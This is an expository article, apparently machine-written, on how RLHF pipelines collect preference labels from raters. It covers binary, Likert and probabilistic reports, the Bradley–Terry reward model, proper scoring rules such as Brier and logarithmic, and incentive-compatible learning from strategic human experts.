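# Binary choices or probabilities: what to ask of raters who compare AI outputs

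## What do human raters report, and what is done with it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a language model on people's judgments of its answers. It suits qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as whether an explanation is clear or a refusal tactful. Usually, raters compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns from the comparisons to score any answer. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. Everything the language model learns this way comes through the raters' reports, and in most projects each report contains very little information.

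A rater, in what follows, is whoever makes the comparison: usually a paid worker, sometimes a user of the product, sometimes another language model.

### One comparison

The rater sees a prompt and two responses, A and B. Suppose the prompt asks for an explanation of compound interest for a twelve-year-old. A is short and tells a story about pocket money, while B is longer and includes a formula. The rater thinks most readers would prefer A and, if asked how confident they are, would say 70%. The form the rater fills in determines how much of this judgment the developer learns.

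In the simplest form, a binary report, the rater picks A or B. Some forms add a tie, as the public comparison site Arena does. Many use a Likert scale, a short ordered list of verbal labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a five-point version with a tie in the middle and an eight-point version, from Anthropic's early work, which has no middle point for a tie because its number of steps is even. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) uses a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset built with a six-step scale. Raters marked one response as slightly better, better or much better than the other, or ticked "Neither response is valid", and added a sentence or two of justification. Three to five people judged each of more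 than 40,000 pairs.

A form could also ask raters for a probabilistic report, which is a number from 0 to 1 assigned to a defined event. For example, a rater might assign 0.7 to "most readers would prefer A." None of the common collection interfaces that Lambert describes has a field for such a number.

A Likert label can differ from that number because it may reflect how much better one response is rather than how sure the rater is. If two responses are identical except for a typo in B, the rater is nearly certain that A is better, but the difference is very small. If one of two answers to a medical question is dangerously wrong and the rater can't tell which, the difference is large, but the rater has almost no idea which answer is better. Both raters might well tick "slightly better", the first to report a weak preference and the second to report doubt. The NVIDIA scale is worded in terms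 of strength, yet Wang and colleagues describe its "slightly better" labels as hedged judgments. They also found that raters from one vendor mostly chose the stronger labels, while those from another clustered near the middle. They suspect a difference in training, though the prompts differed too.

### From labels to a reward model

Pairwise comparisons have stayed common because they are simple and fit naturally with probabilistic models of choice, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The model of choice is nearly always the one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a score, and it makes the chance that a judge prefers A to B depend only on the difference between the two scores. Write d for the reward of A minus the reward of B. Then

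P(A preferred to B) = σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

The logistic function, σ, turns any gap into a number between 0 and 1. A gap of zero gives 0.5. A gap of 0.85 gives 1 / (1 + 0.427), or about 0.70, so a reward model that matched our rater would score the pocket-money answer 0.85 above the other one. Adding 10 to every score would leave the gaps, and therefore the probabilities, unchanged.

To fit the scores, a developer needs a measure of how badly they match the labels. The standard choice is the cross-entropy loss. For a pair with label z, where z = 1 means that the rater chose A and z = 0 that the rater chose B, it is

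L = −z · log σ(d) − (1 − z) · log(1 − σ(d)).

When z = 1, the second term vanishes and the loss is −log σ(d), the form most papers print, but the formula also works for any z between 0 and 1. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is σ(d) − z, so training widens the gap when the predicted probability is below the label and narrows it when the probability is above. With z = 0.7, the loss is lowest at σ(d) = 0.7, which is a gap of 0.85. With z = 1, a larger gap always lowers the loss on that pair, so only the other pairs or the end of training limit the gap. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) builds its method on this loss, with labels anywhere between 0 and 1, and shows that the same idea applies to direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

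So the training code can use richer reports than binary choices. A developer can give it a binary choice, a rater's stated probability, or the share of a panel that chose A. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a soft label as that share. The arithmetic is the same for all three, though they mean quite different things.

Even with soft labels, the Bradley–Terry model has only one quantity per pair, the gap, to represent both the strength of the preference and the degree of agreement. If 70% of people strongly prefer A and the rest strongly prefer B, the fitted gap is 0.85. It would also be 0.85 if everyone mildly preferred A but chose B by mistake 30% of the time. Fang and colleagues say that disagreement shrinks the margin between the two rewards, whereas a better model would represent it separately as uncertainty.

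### What one bit costs

The usual justification for training a model to predict probabilities from labels that are only ever 0 or 1 is that each label can be treated as one random draw. If the true chance of A being preferred is q, the rater reports "A" with probability q and "B" otherwise, so the average of many labels approaches q. Since the loss is linear in the label z, seven labels of 1 and three of 0 on the same pair add up to the same loss as ten labels of 0.7.

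The source of the randomness is less settled than the formula suggests. Liu and colleagues attribute it to differences between people, with q as the share of the population that prefers A and each rater as a random member of that population. But the same person can also answer differently on different occasions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, with their earlier answers hidden, and chose the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. If every answer were an independent draw at fixed odds, that rate would correspond to odds of 80 to 20, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. With only ten people, the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower, but the result makes it hard to treat a single binary choice as a person's settled view.

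Relying on draws requires a lot of them. By the textbook formula, given in MacEwan University's *10.4 Margin of Error and Sample Size Calculation for Proportion*, estimating a proportion q to within E at 95% confidence takes q(1 − q)(1.96/E)² independent observations. For q near 0.7 and E = 0.05, that is about 320 labels for a single pair of responses. A careful project collects three to five, which is too few to show reliably even which response the population prefers. When 70% of the population prefers A, the majority of a three-person panel will prefer B about 22% of the time, and the majority of a five-person panel about 16%.

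Nobody collects 320 labels per pair, but reward models still work because fitting them pools information across thousands of similar pairs. Pooling is less useful for someone who wants to know about one particular pair, such as whether it is a near-tie or a clear win.

Finer reports can sharply reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose raters can also mark a tie, scored as 0.5, and that on our pair 60% do so and 40% choose A. The average label is still 0.7, but the variance falls from 0.21 to 0.06, and the same formula now calls for about 93 labels. This example follows a construction that Liu and colleagues give for any scale, and it relies on their one assumption, that the average label on each pair equals the true share whatever scale the raters use. If a rater knew that 70% of people prefer A, a single report of 0.7 would be enough. Real raters have only a belief b about that share,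 which may be wrong, and a report p = 0.7 is only as good as the belief behind it. Still, the report conveys that belief, whereas a rater at 0.51 and a rater at 0.99 would both answer "A" in a binary choice.

### What happens to graded labels

Given all this, one might expect developers to hold on to whatever detail they collect. Mostly they do not. Lambert calls it the most common practice to reduce graded labels to a "chosen" and a "rejected" response. Anthropic's eight steps ended up as one bit for the reward model. For Llama 3, as Liu and colleagues recount, Meta's raters used four levels of preference; the developers merged the top two and discarded every comparison on the lower two. (For Llama 2 they had used the levels to set a margin in the loss, a term that they later dropped.)

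In the NVIDIA pipeline, Wang and colleagues reduce each pair's labels to one whole number. They keep the three labels that agree best, drop the pair if those differ by more than two steps, and otherwise average the three and round to the nearest whole number. Pairs that round to zero stay in the public dataset but are not used to train the reward model. If two raters think A is slightly better and one thinks B is slightly better, the average is a third of a step, which rounds to zero, so the pair is left out of training. Yet two-to-one splits are the kind of evidence that would show when a probability is near 0.7.

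One reason to discard these pairs is that weak labels are noisier. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on the "much better" comparisons because the "slightly better" ones held up poorly when people repeated them. This is sensible if the aim is a clean ranking, but if the aim is a probability, it removes most of the cases in which the probability is far from 0 and 1 and makes human preference look more decided than it is.

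### Raters who want something

The raters discussed so far have been honest but noisy. A strategic rater chooses the report that serves their own interests, whether or not it matches their belief b. They may want money, or a good record if the platform gives more weight or better work to raters who have one. They may also want to influence the trained model. For example, a rater who likes short answers would want future models to give short answers.

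Averaging gives a rater who wants to influence the result a reason to exaggerate. Suppose a developer averages five raters' numbers, and the first four average 0.5. The fifth rater believes 0.7 and wants the mean as close to that as possible. Reporting 0.7 brings the mean to 0.54, while reporting 1 brings it to 0.6. Raters can also exaggerate with binary choices, since someone who would honestly pick the shorter answer in 70% of similar pairs can pick it every time. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that standard RLHF is vulnerable to this, because when labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, the result of training changes continuously with how intense a rater makes their preferences appear.

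The evidence on how often raters behave this way is indirect. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, point to workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk who gave false answers to screening questions to reach better-paid tasks. These workers lied about their qualifications rather than about which response is better. Hao and Duan also cite the "wet bias" of weather forecasters, who overstate small chances of rain, and interpret it as an attempt to gain influence. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, cite the same habit (a 5% chance announced as 25%) but attribute it to people's dislike of being surprised by rain. Under both explanations, forecasters misstate their beliefs, and a system that takes their reports at face value inherits the distortion.

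The theory that deals with this, called prediction with expert advice, is older than RLHF. Many experts predict a long series of yes-or-no events. In each round, every expert forms a belief b and submits a report p, which may differ from b. The learner weights the experts and combines their reports into its own prediction. Once the outcome y, 1 or 0, is known, the learner cuts the weights of the experts whose reports were far from it. In one common version, it multiplies each weight by 1 − η(p − y)², where η is a small step size. With η = 0.4 and two experts on equal weights, reports of 0.9 and 0.4 followed by y = 1 leave the first expert with about 54% of the total weight. One round changes the weights only a little, but over hundreds of rounds the weight shifts to the experts who have been accurate.

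Such a scheme is incentive compatible if reporting the true belief is always a best strategy for each participant. The learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single expert in hindsight, and the learner has "no regret" if its average regret per round goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. When experts may lie, Roughgarden and Schrijvers calculate the best expert's loss from what that expert believed, not what the expert reported. This test is stricter, because a learner could otherwise achieve low regret by doing only as well as reports that its own rules had made less accurate.

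Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, apply this setting to RLHF. Their experts are raters who want as much weight as they can get, and the outcome is which response customers prefer once the model is in use. They prove that plain averaging, which never changes the weights, can leave the learner with regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds, because it never identifies the best rater. Their later paper uses events such as congestion on a given road between 5:20 and 5:40 pm, which road sensors can confirm afterwards.

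In both papers, each rater submits a number between 0 and 1, which is later checked against an outcome. In ordinary preference data, raters tick a box, most pipelines reduce the answer to one bit, and there is no outcome to check it against. For a question such as which explanation of compound interest is better, it is not obvious what the outcome would be. Whether honesty is a rater's best policy depends on the form of the report and the scoring rule used to evaluate it, so a guarantee proved for numbers may not hold for bits or labels. Which forms of report make honesty the best policy, and what can be guaranteed about a learner that uses them?

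## What does a scoring rule guarantee for a probability, for one bit and for a Likert label?

Suppose a developer will later show both explanations of compound interest to a panel of readers and count their votes. Let y = 1 if the panel prefers A, the pocket-money story, and y = 0 if it prefers B. The rater believes with probability b = 0.7 that A will win. A scoring rule is a formula that turns the rater's report p and the outcome y into a number, either a reward or a loss. In *Power Diagram Detection with Applications to Information Elicitation*, Borgwardt and Frongillo (2017) describe a sequence in which the developer announces the rule, the rater reports, the outcome becomes known, and the developer pays what the rule prescribes. Since nobody knows y when the rater reports, a rater who cares about the payment has to go by its expected value, which they can only calculate from their own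 b.

A rule is proper if, for every belief b, the honest report p = b does at least as well in expectation as any other report. It is strictly proper if the honest report does better than every other. A flat fee is proper but not strictly proper, because the rater earns the same whatever they report. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the term to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy and the idea at least to Good in 1952. Meteorologists first used the rules to grade forecasts; economists later adopted them to elicit beliefs, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).

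### Why honesty is the best report under the Brier rule

The Brier loss is (p − y)². The rater expects y = 1 with probability b and y = 0 with probability 1 − b, so the expected loss from reporting p is

b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p² = p² − 2bp + b = (p − b)² + b(1 − b).

The rater cannot change b(1 − b), which reflects how uncertain the event looks to them. The other term, (p − b)², is the expected loss that misreporting adds. It is zero at p = b and positive everywhere else, so only the honest report minimizes the expected loss, which makes the Brier rule strictly proper. If b = 0.7, the expected loss is 0.21 for an honest report, 0.25 for a report of 0.5, and 0.30 for a report of 1.

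This argument holds even if the rater's belief b is wrong. If panels choose A in only 40% of such cases, an honest rater who reports 0.7 still expects an average loss of 0.21 but will actually average (0.7 − 0.4)² + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.33. The rule gives raters a reason to report what they believe, and their accumulated losses then show how accurate those beliefs were.

The other common choice is the logarithmic rule, with a loss of −log p if y = 1 and −log(1 − p) if y = 0. A rater with b = 0.7 expects a loss of about 0.61 from reporting 0.7 honestly and about 0.69 from reporting 0.5. Reporting 1 gives an infinite expected loss, since the panel might choose B. The cross-entropy loss used to train reward models has the same formula, with σ(d) as p and the label as y. So a developer who fits a reward model already applies a strictly proper rule to the model, but not to the raters.

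The logarithmic rule's infinite penalty is a drawback when people give the probabilities. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compared four sets of solar-flare forecasts. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts ranked third by average Brier loss but last by average logarithmic loss, which was infinite. A single event that the forecaster had declared impossible is enough to make the average infinite. The paper also quotes the economist Reinhard Selten, who found it unacceptable to treat that mistake as unforgivable. A rater who types 100% to mean "very sure" would also receive an infinite penalty if the other answer turned out to be correct.

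Savage showed in 1971 that a single recipe produces both rules. Take a convex function φ on the interval from 0 to 1, meaning a curve that never dips below any of its tangents, and let the loss be

S(p, y) = φ(y) − φ(p) − φ′(p)(y − p).

This is the height of the curve above its tangent at p, measured at the outcome y. Averaging over the two outcomes with belief b gives

[bφ(1) + (1 − b)φ(0) − φ(b)] + [φ(b) − φ(p) − φ′(p)(b − p)].

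The first bracket doesn't depend on p. The second is again the height of the curve above its tangent at p, now measured at b, so it is never negative and is zero when p = b. With φ(t) = t², the two brackets are b(1 − b) and (p − b)², which gives the Brier rule. Gneiting and Raftery prove this result rigorously, along with its converse that every proper rule, apart from degenerate cases, comes from some convex function. The rule is strictly proper if the curve bends everywhere. If the curve has a straight stretch, all the beliefs along it share one tangent, so the rule gives them all the same score.

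### Absolute loss

It may seem that any sensible measure of distance between report and outcome would do. The obvious candidate is the absolute loss |p − y|, and it fails. Its expected value is

b(1 − p) + (1 − b)p = b + (1 − 2b)p,

which is a straight line in p. When b is above 1/2 the line slopes down and the best report is 1; when b is below 1/2 the best report is 0. Our rater would expect a loss of 0.42 from reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 from reporting 1. Only a rater at exactly 0.5 has no reason to exaggerate, and that rater has no reason to be honest either, since every report does equally well.

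*Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) describes a general way to repair an improper scoring rule, which is to work out the report a self-interested forecaster would give and score the honest forecaster as though they had given it. Applied to absolute loss, the repair yields the zero-one rule, which assigns a loss of 0 to a probability on the correct side of 1/2 and 1 to a probability on the wrong side. A developer who scores probabilities by absolute loss can therefore expect raters who have noticed the incentive to give one bit each. Well-known algorithms for learning from experts nevertheless use absolute loss.

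A calculation in their appendix covers the other powers of the distance. Under |p − y| raised to a power a greater than 1, the best report satisfies

p / (1 − p) = (b / (1 − b))^(1/(a − 1)).

Only a = 2 gives p = b. With a = 1.5 our rater should report about 0.84, and with a = 3 about 0.60. These distortions are harmless in principle, because different beliefs still lead to different reports, so a developer who knows the formula can work out the belief from the report. At a = 1 raters should report either 0 or 1, so nobody can recover their original beliefs.

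### What the guarantee assumes

The derivation for the Brier rule assumes that the developer observes the outcome, that the rater values the score linearly, and that the rater has no other stake in the report or the outcome.

The score can't be calculated without y. *Eliciting truthful answers to multiple-choice questions* (Lambert and Shoham, 2009) bases payments on an outcome the questioner "will eventually observe". The developer doesn't have to observe y for every pair. If a panel judges one comparison in ten, chosen at random regardless of the reports, raters still do best by reporting honestly on all ten. The incentive is a tenth as strong, however, unless the developer raises the payments tenfold.

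The derivation also assumes that the rater wants to maximise expected score. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) points out that classical scoring rules implicitly assume an expert who maximises expected utility, and the calculation above further assumes that utility rises linearly with the score. Suppose the rater receives 1 − (p − y)² dollars but dislikes risk, so that their utility grows with the square root of the payment. With b = 0.7, their best report is then about 0.65, because moving toward 0.5 narrows the gap between the two possible payments. A developer who sees 0.65 can't tell this rater from a risk-neutral one who believes 0.65. More generally, *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) states that without some restriction on people's utilities, infinitely many beliefs, some above the report and some below, are consistent with the same report.

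One remedy, from Hossain and Okui, is to pay raters in chances of winning a fixed prize. A rater who reports p wins with probability 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the panel prefers A and 0 if it prefers B. A report of 0.7 therefore gives a 91% chance of the prize if the panel prefers A and 51% if it prefers B. If our rater believes the probability of A is 0.7, their overall chance of winning is 79% if they report 0.7, 75% if they report 0.5 and 70% if they report 1. Since only two payments are possible, the rater's attitude to risk doesn't affect which report they choose, at least if they take probabilities at face value.

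Competition between raters breaks linearity in the opposite direction. Suppose two raters both believe 0.7, and a bonus goes to whichever has the smaller Brier loss on this pair. If one reports 0.7, the other can report 0.8 and have a 70% chance of winning, because the panel will probably prefer A, instead of a certain tie. A platform that pays by leaderboard position therefore doesn't offer the incentives of the Brier rule, whatever formula it uses to compute the leaderboard. Rescaling scores can also weaken the incentive to report honestly. Meteorologists often convert average scores to "skill scores", which measure improvement over a reference forecast. Gneiting and Raftery warn that these are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper, although for the Brier version the gain from misreporting fades as forecasts accumulate.

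The remaining condition is that the rater cares only about their score. Prelec (2019), in *"Truth serum" mechanisms for survey research*, makes the same assumption for a related family of methods, that respondents have "no preferences apart from maximizing their score". A rater who wants future models to give short answers breaks this assumption. Let c be the amount of score such a rater would give up to move their report on A, the shorter answer, from 0 to 1. Their expected loss, net of this benefit, is (p − b)² + b(1 − b) − cp, which is smallest at p = b + c/2. With c = 0.2, our rater, whose b is 0.7, reports 0.8. With c = 0.6 or more, they report 1.

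An interest in the outcome alone does less harm. If the rater wants A to win the vote, has no influence over it, and values the score linearly, the best report is still b, because the report doesn't change how pleased they would be if A won. A risk-averse rater who wants A to win would shade the report toward B to insure against disappointment. A rater with influence over the vote, such as one who also sits on the panel, could vote to make their own forecast come true.

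A scoring rule can also reward dishonest reports when those reports determine which outcome the developer sees. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) reviews work on this problem. A decision-maker asks an expert how each possible action would turn out, takes one, and can score only the forecast for that action. Suppose a developer asks for the probability that users will be satisfied with each of two answers and ships the one with the higher number. The rater believes 0.7 for A and 0.05 for B. If the rater reports honestly, the developer ships A, and the expected Brier loss is 0.21. If the rater reports 0 for A and 0.05 for B, the developer ships B, which is nearly useless, and the expected loss is 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05. The rater's score improves because B's failure is easy to predict. The developer can avoid this by having a panel vote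 on both answers regardless of the reports.

### One bit

Suppose the form offers only "A" and "B", and the developer pays 1 for a choice that matches the panel's and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is b for choosing A and 1 − b for choosing B. An honest rater, who chooses the side they think the panel is more likely to choose, therefore expects to earn |2b − 1| more than by choosing the other side. The margin is 0.40 for our rater at 0.7, 0.10 at 0.55, and 0 at 0.5.

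So a binary report can be incentive compatible, under the same conditions as before, but it elicits only whether b exceeds 1/2. A rater with b = 0.99 expects to earn almost twice as much as one with b = 0.51, but the developer sees the same choice from both. Dimitriadis and colleagues classify the zero-one loss as proper but not strictly proper for this reason. The same holds for longer lists of outcomes. Borgwardt and Frongillo observe that paying 1 for correctly naming tomorrow's weather as sun, rain or snow elicits the most likely of the three, but not their probabilities.

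The threshold doesn't have to be 1/2. If a correct "A" pays 1 and a correct "B" pays 3, choosing A is better only when b > 3(1 − b), that is, when b is above 0.75. A developer can place the cut wherever it is most useful, but one bit gives one cut. (An average of such bets over all thresholds, equally weighted, is the Brier rule again.)

One advantage of the single bit is that the Brier rule only weakly discourages small errors, which is where precision would matter. Misreporting a probability by 0.1 lowers the expected score by 0.01, whatever the rater believes. If a perfect forecast earns ten cents and the worst possible one earns nothing, a rater who thinks 0.7 but says 0.8 loses a tenth of a cent on average, which few people would probably notice. A rater who believes 0.55 and picks the wrong side under the one-bit scheme loses a full cent on average, while the same rater reporting 0.45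 under the Brier rule loses a tenth of a cent. Raising the stakes multiplies all these amounts by the same factor.

The two rules differ more in how they reward effort than in how they reward honesty. Suppose a rater would guess 0.5 without reading the responses, and careful reading moves them to either 0.7 or 0.3. Under the Brier rule, reading lowers their expected loss from 0.25 to 0.21, a gain of 0.04. Under payment for a correct call, it raises their expected reward from 0.5 to 0.7, a gain of 0.20. In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022) asked which rule with scores between 0 and 1 rewards this kind of effort most. They found that the best rule's expected reward, plotted against the rater's belief, forms a V with its lowest point at the belief held before any effort. When that starting belief is 1/2, the best rule is payment for a correct call. The Brier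 rule can do arbitrarily worse, because its gain is the square of the change in belief. Moving from 0.5 to 0.55 gains the rater 0.0025 under the Brier rule and 0.05 under payment for a correct call.

I would not read this as a case for collecting one bit, because of two other results in the same analysis. First, if the developer doesn't know the starting belief, the quadratic rule comes within a constant factor of the best rule anyone could choose without knowing it. Second, mixing a small share of a strictly proper rule into any proper rule makes the mixture strictly proper. A developer can therefore ask for a probability, pay mostly for being on the right side of 1/2, and pay a little according to the Brier score.

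### Any short list of answers

Some forms offer a handful of options, which is more than one bit but less detailed than a number. Each option r pays one amount if y = 1 and another if y = 0, so its expected payment is a straight line in the rater's belief b, running from the y = 0 payment at b = 0 to the y = 1 payment at b = 1. The rater picks the option whose line is highest at their own belief. If one line is highest at both b = 0.2 and b = 0.6, it is also highest everywhere between them, because another straight line can't be above it in the middle without being above it at one of the ends. The beliefs for which a given option is best therefore form an interval.

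This rules out some questions that seem natural. For example, a form might include a box marked "I have a strong view" for raters whose belief is below 0.2 or above 0.8. If payments based on the panel's vote make that box the best answer in both ranges, they also make it a best answer at 0.5. The form would have to ask for the direction of the view too.

Conversely, suitable payments can produce any division of the range into intervals. Kahng, Kehne and Procaccia, in *Strategyproof Mean Estimation from Multiple-Choice Questions*, apply this to a university that asks admitted students whether their likelihood of accepting is "High", "Medium" or "Low". They suggest defining "Low" as a probability from 0 to 1/3, and paying students according to the answer and the eventual decision, perhaps by refunding part of the application fee. Scoring the three options as 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6 under the Brier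 rule would put the cut-offs at 1/3 and 2/3.

Lambert and Shoham proved a general theorem for beliefs about any finite set of outcomes: payments can elicit a finite set of answers exactly when the sets of beliefs that lead to each answer are the cells of a power diagram. Frongillo and Kash extended the theorem to other kinds of private information. In a power diagram, each answer has a weight and a point called its site. A belief belongs to the answer for which the squared distance to the site, minus the weight, is smallest. If the weights are equal, every belief belongs to the answer with the nearest site. Increasing an answer's weight enlarges its cell and shrinks the neighbouring cells.

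For a yes-or-no event, the cells are intervals. The full condition matters once the panel can also declare a tie, because beliefs about three outcomes fill a triangle. According to an abstract for Caltech's *Bray Theory Workshop*, it isn't enough then for each cell to be convex. Some divisions of the triangle into convex cells have no payments that support them. Borgwardt and Frongillo give an efficient test of whether a proposed division does.

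### A five-point scale with a score

A developer could announce that each label on a familiar Likert scale counts as a stated probability that the panel will prefer A, and that the Brier loss will be applied to that probability.

| Label | Counts as | Loss if panel prefers A | Loss if panel prefers B | Best for beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B much better | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0 to 0.2 |
| B slightly better | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
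| About the same | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| A slightly better | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| A much better | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.8 to 1 |

The last column follows from the earlier derivation. A label that counts as v has an expected loss of (v − b)² + b(1 − b), so the rater minimizes it by choosing the label whose value is nearest to b. The cut-offs therefore fall halfway between neighbouring values, at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and a rater exactly at a cut-off is indifferent between the two labels. Our rater at 0.7 ticks "A slightly better", as do raters at 0.61 and 0.79. Raters at 0.51 and 0.99, who gave the same answer on the binary form, now give different ones. Rounding to a label adds at most 0.01 to a rater's expected loss.

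Assigning different values to the labels would change what they mean. If the five labels counted as 0, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 1, the cut-offs would move to 0.2, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.8, and a rater at 0.58 would switch from "About the same" to "A slightly better" without changing their belief. The cut-offs also depend on the scoring rule: under the logarithmic rule with the original values, the boundary between "slightly" and "much" better is about 0.81.

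Fixed cut-offs also leave a bias that adding raters doesn't remove. If everyone's belief is just above 0.6, everyone ticks the label worth 0.7, and the average is off by nearly 0.1. Kahng and colleagues avoid this by shifting the cut-offs at random for each person, so that the rounding errors are independent and tend to cancel. With five options and 25 people, the typical error of the average is at most 0.025 by their bound. A developer can shift the cut-offs only because the payments determine where they are.

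Scoring a scale this way gives it a precise meaning, though perhaps not the one its wording suggests. The expected payments depend only on b, so the best answer doesn't depend on how much better the rater thinks A is. For the two responses that differ only by a typo, a rater who is nearly certain that the panel's choice is A should tick "A much better". Measuring preference strength would require a separate outcome, such as how large an improvement the panel members report, and a rule for scoring forecasts of it.

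Ordinary Likert labels are not scored, so nothing determines whether a rater with a belief of 0.7 should choose "slightly better" or "much better", and neither choice is a lie. Written guidelines could define the labels, for instance by reserving "much better" for raters who are at least 80% sure, but a definition alone gives nobody a reason to follow it. Without a definition, raters supply their own. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, list among the long-documented findings of behavioural science that people "interpret identical questions differently". The two NVIDIA vendors whose raters used the scale so differently may both have employed honest people with different cut-offs. The question of which group reported truthfully has no answer, because the scale does not define a truthful label.

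## What do expert-learning algorithms lose when experts report only one bit?

A learner that rewards experts with influence rather than money can keep their reports honest and still do almost as well as the best expert, provided that the experts report probabilities. If they report only one bit, only part of this guarantee holds, and we can calculate how much is lost.

### Experts who want weight

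Roughgarden and Schrijvers assume that experts care only about the weight the learner gives them. After each round, the learner multiplies an expert's weight by f(p, y), a positive number that depends only on the report and the outcome. An expert with belief b expects their new weight to be their current weight times

b · f(p, 1) + (1 − b) · f(p, 0).

The expert can't change their current weight, so they pick the p that maximizes this expression, which is also the expected score of p under the scoring rule f. An honest report is therefore always optimal if and only if f is proper, and it is always the only optimal report if and only if f is strictly proper.

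The usual update with Brier loss, f = 1 − η(p − y)², passes this test. With η = 0.4, an expert who believes 0.7 expects to keep 91.6% of their weight if they report honestly and 88% if they report 1. The logarithmic rule doesn't work here, because an expert's weight would become infinitely negative if an outcome they had declared impossible occurred even once.

Collusion doesn't help the experts either. Nobody's new weight depends on anyone else's report, so a group's expected total weight is highest when every member is honest. (A group that wants to push the learner's prediction in some direction is another matter.)

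### How absolute loss turns numbers into bits

The goal is sometimes to minimize a learner's absolute loss rather than its Brier loss. A learner that must choose a side, and chooses A with probability q, is wrong with probability |q − y|, which is its absolute loss. FiveThirtyEight, a US site that combined election polls, was rating pollsters mainly by absolute loss when Roughgarden and Schrijvers wrote. The update that matches absolute loss is f = 1 − η|p − y|, but as shown earlier, this loss rewards reports of 0 or 1.

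In Roughgarden and Schrijvers' example, two experts start with equal weights. The first believes that y = 1 with probability 0.49, and the second is certain that y = 1. To maximize their expected weights, the first reports 0 and the second reports 1. The average belief is 0.745, which favours y = 1, but the learner receives one vote for each outcome and has to break a tie.

They then ask how bad this can get over a long run when the outcomes are the worst possible for the learner. They measure this by dividing the learner's total absolute loss by that of the best expert, with the expert's loss computed from what the expert believed.

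| Learner | Experts' reports | Worst-case ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks a side | Honest by assumption | 2 |
| Always picks a side, absolute-loss update | 0 or 1, out of self-interest | At least 4 |
| Always picks a side, spherical update | Honest out of self-interest | At most 2 + √2, about 3.41 |
| May randomize | Honest by assumption | Approaches 1 |
| May randomize, Brier update | Honest out of self-interest | At most 2.62 |

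The ratios of 2 and 4 come from the same kind of example. Suppose one expert always reports 0, the other always reports 1, and the outcome always goes against the learner. After 1,000 rounds the learner has made 1,000 mistakes and the better expert at most 500, so the ratio is 2. But if the experts chose those reports out of self-interest, each could have believed 0.49 or 0.51 in every round they got wrong and been certain in every round they got right. The better expert's true loss is then about 250, and the ratio is 4.

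The spherical rule in the third row is strictly proper. It scores an expert by dividing p, the probability the expert placed on the actual outcome, by √(p² + (1 − p)²). It is the best truthful rule in the paper for a learner that must choose 0 or 1 without randomizing. The 2.62 figure requires a learner that randomizes but rounds its prediction to 0 or 1 when it is within 0.382 of either.

With honest experts, randomizing brings the ratio down to 1, so the regret per round goes to zero. Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that no natural algorithm achieves this with self-interested experts and absolute loss. Truthful updates fail because proper rules and absolute loss rank experts differently. Suppose one expert always says 0.5, and another is always certain but alternates between right and wrong. Both average an absolute loss of 0.5, but their average Brier losses are 0.25 and 0.5, so a Brier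 update moves weight toward the cautious expert. If that expert then starts making confident mistakes, the learner keeps following that expert for a long time. Every strictly proper rule that treats the two outcomes alike favours the cautious expert, because it must make 0.5 the best report for someone who believes 0.5. The theorem also covers untruthful updates, under mild conditions on how reports vary with beliefs.

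A learner that follows whoever has the lowest Brier loss so far gives experts the same incentive to distort their reports as a leaderboard bonus does. Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, give an example with one event whose true probability is 0.5. Alice predicts 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Alice is by far the best forecaster, but she can't win, because Bob beats her if the event happens and Charlie beats her if it doesn't. To have a chance, she must report an extreme probability such as 0 or 1. They also mention that the winner of a 2017 basketball forecasting contest on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, admitted to skewing their submitted predictions.

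### Experts who want a larger share

Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) argue in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* that experts care about relative weight. Doubling everyone's weight doesn't change any expert's influence, so an expert should want a larger share of the total. That share is also the chance that a randomizing learner follows the expert's report. Under the standard Brier update, honest reporting is then no longer always an expert's best strategy, because the share also depends on everyone else's weight.

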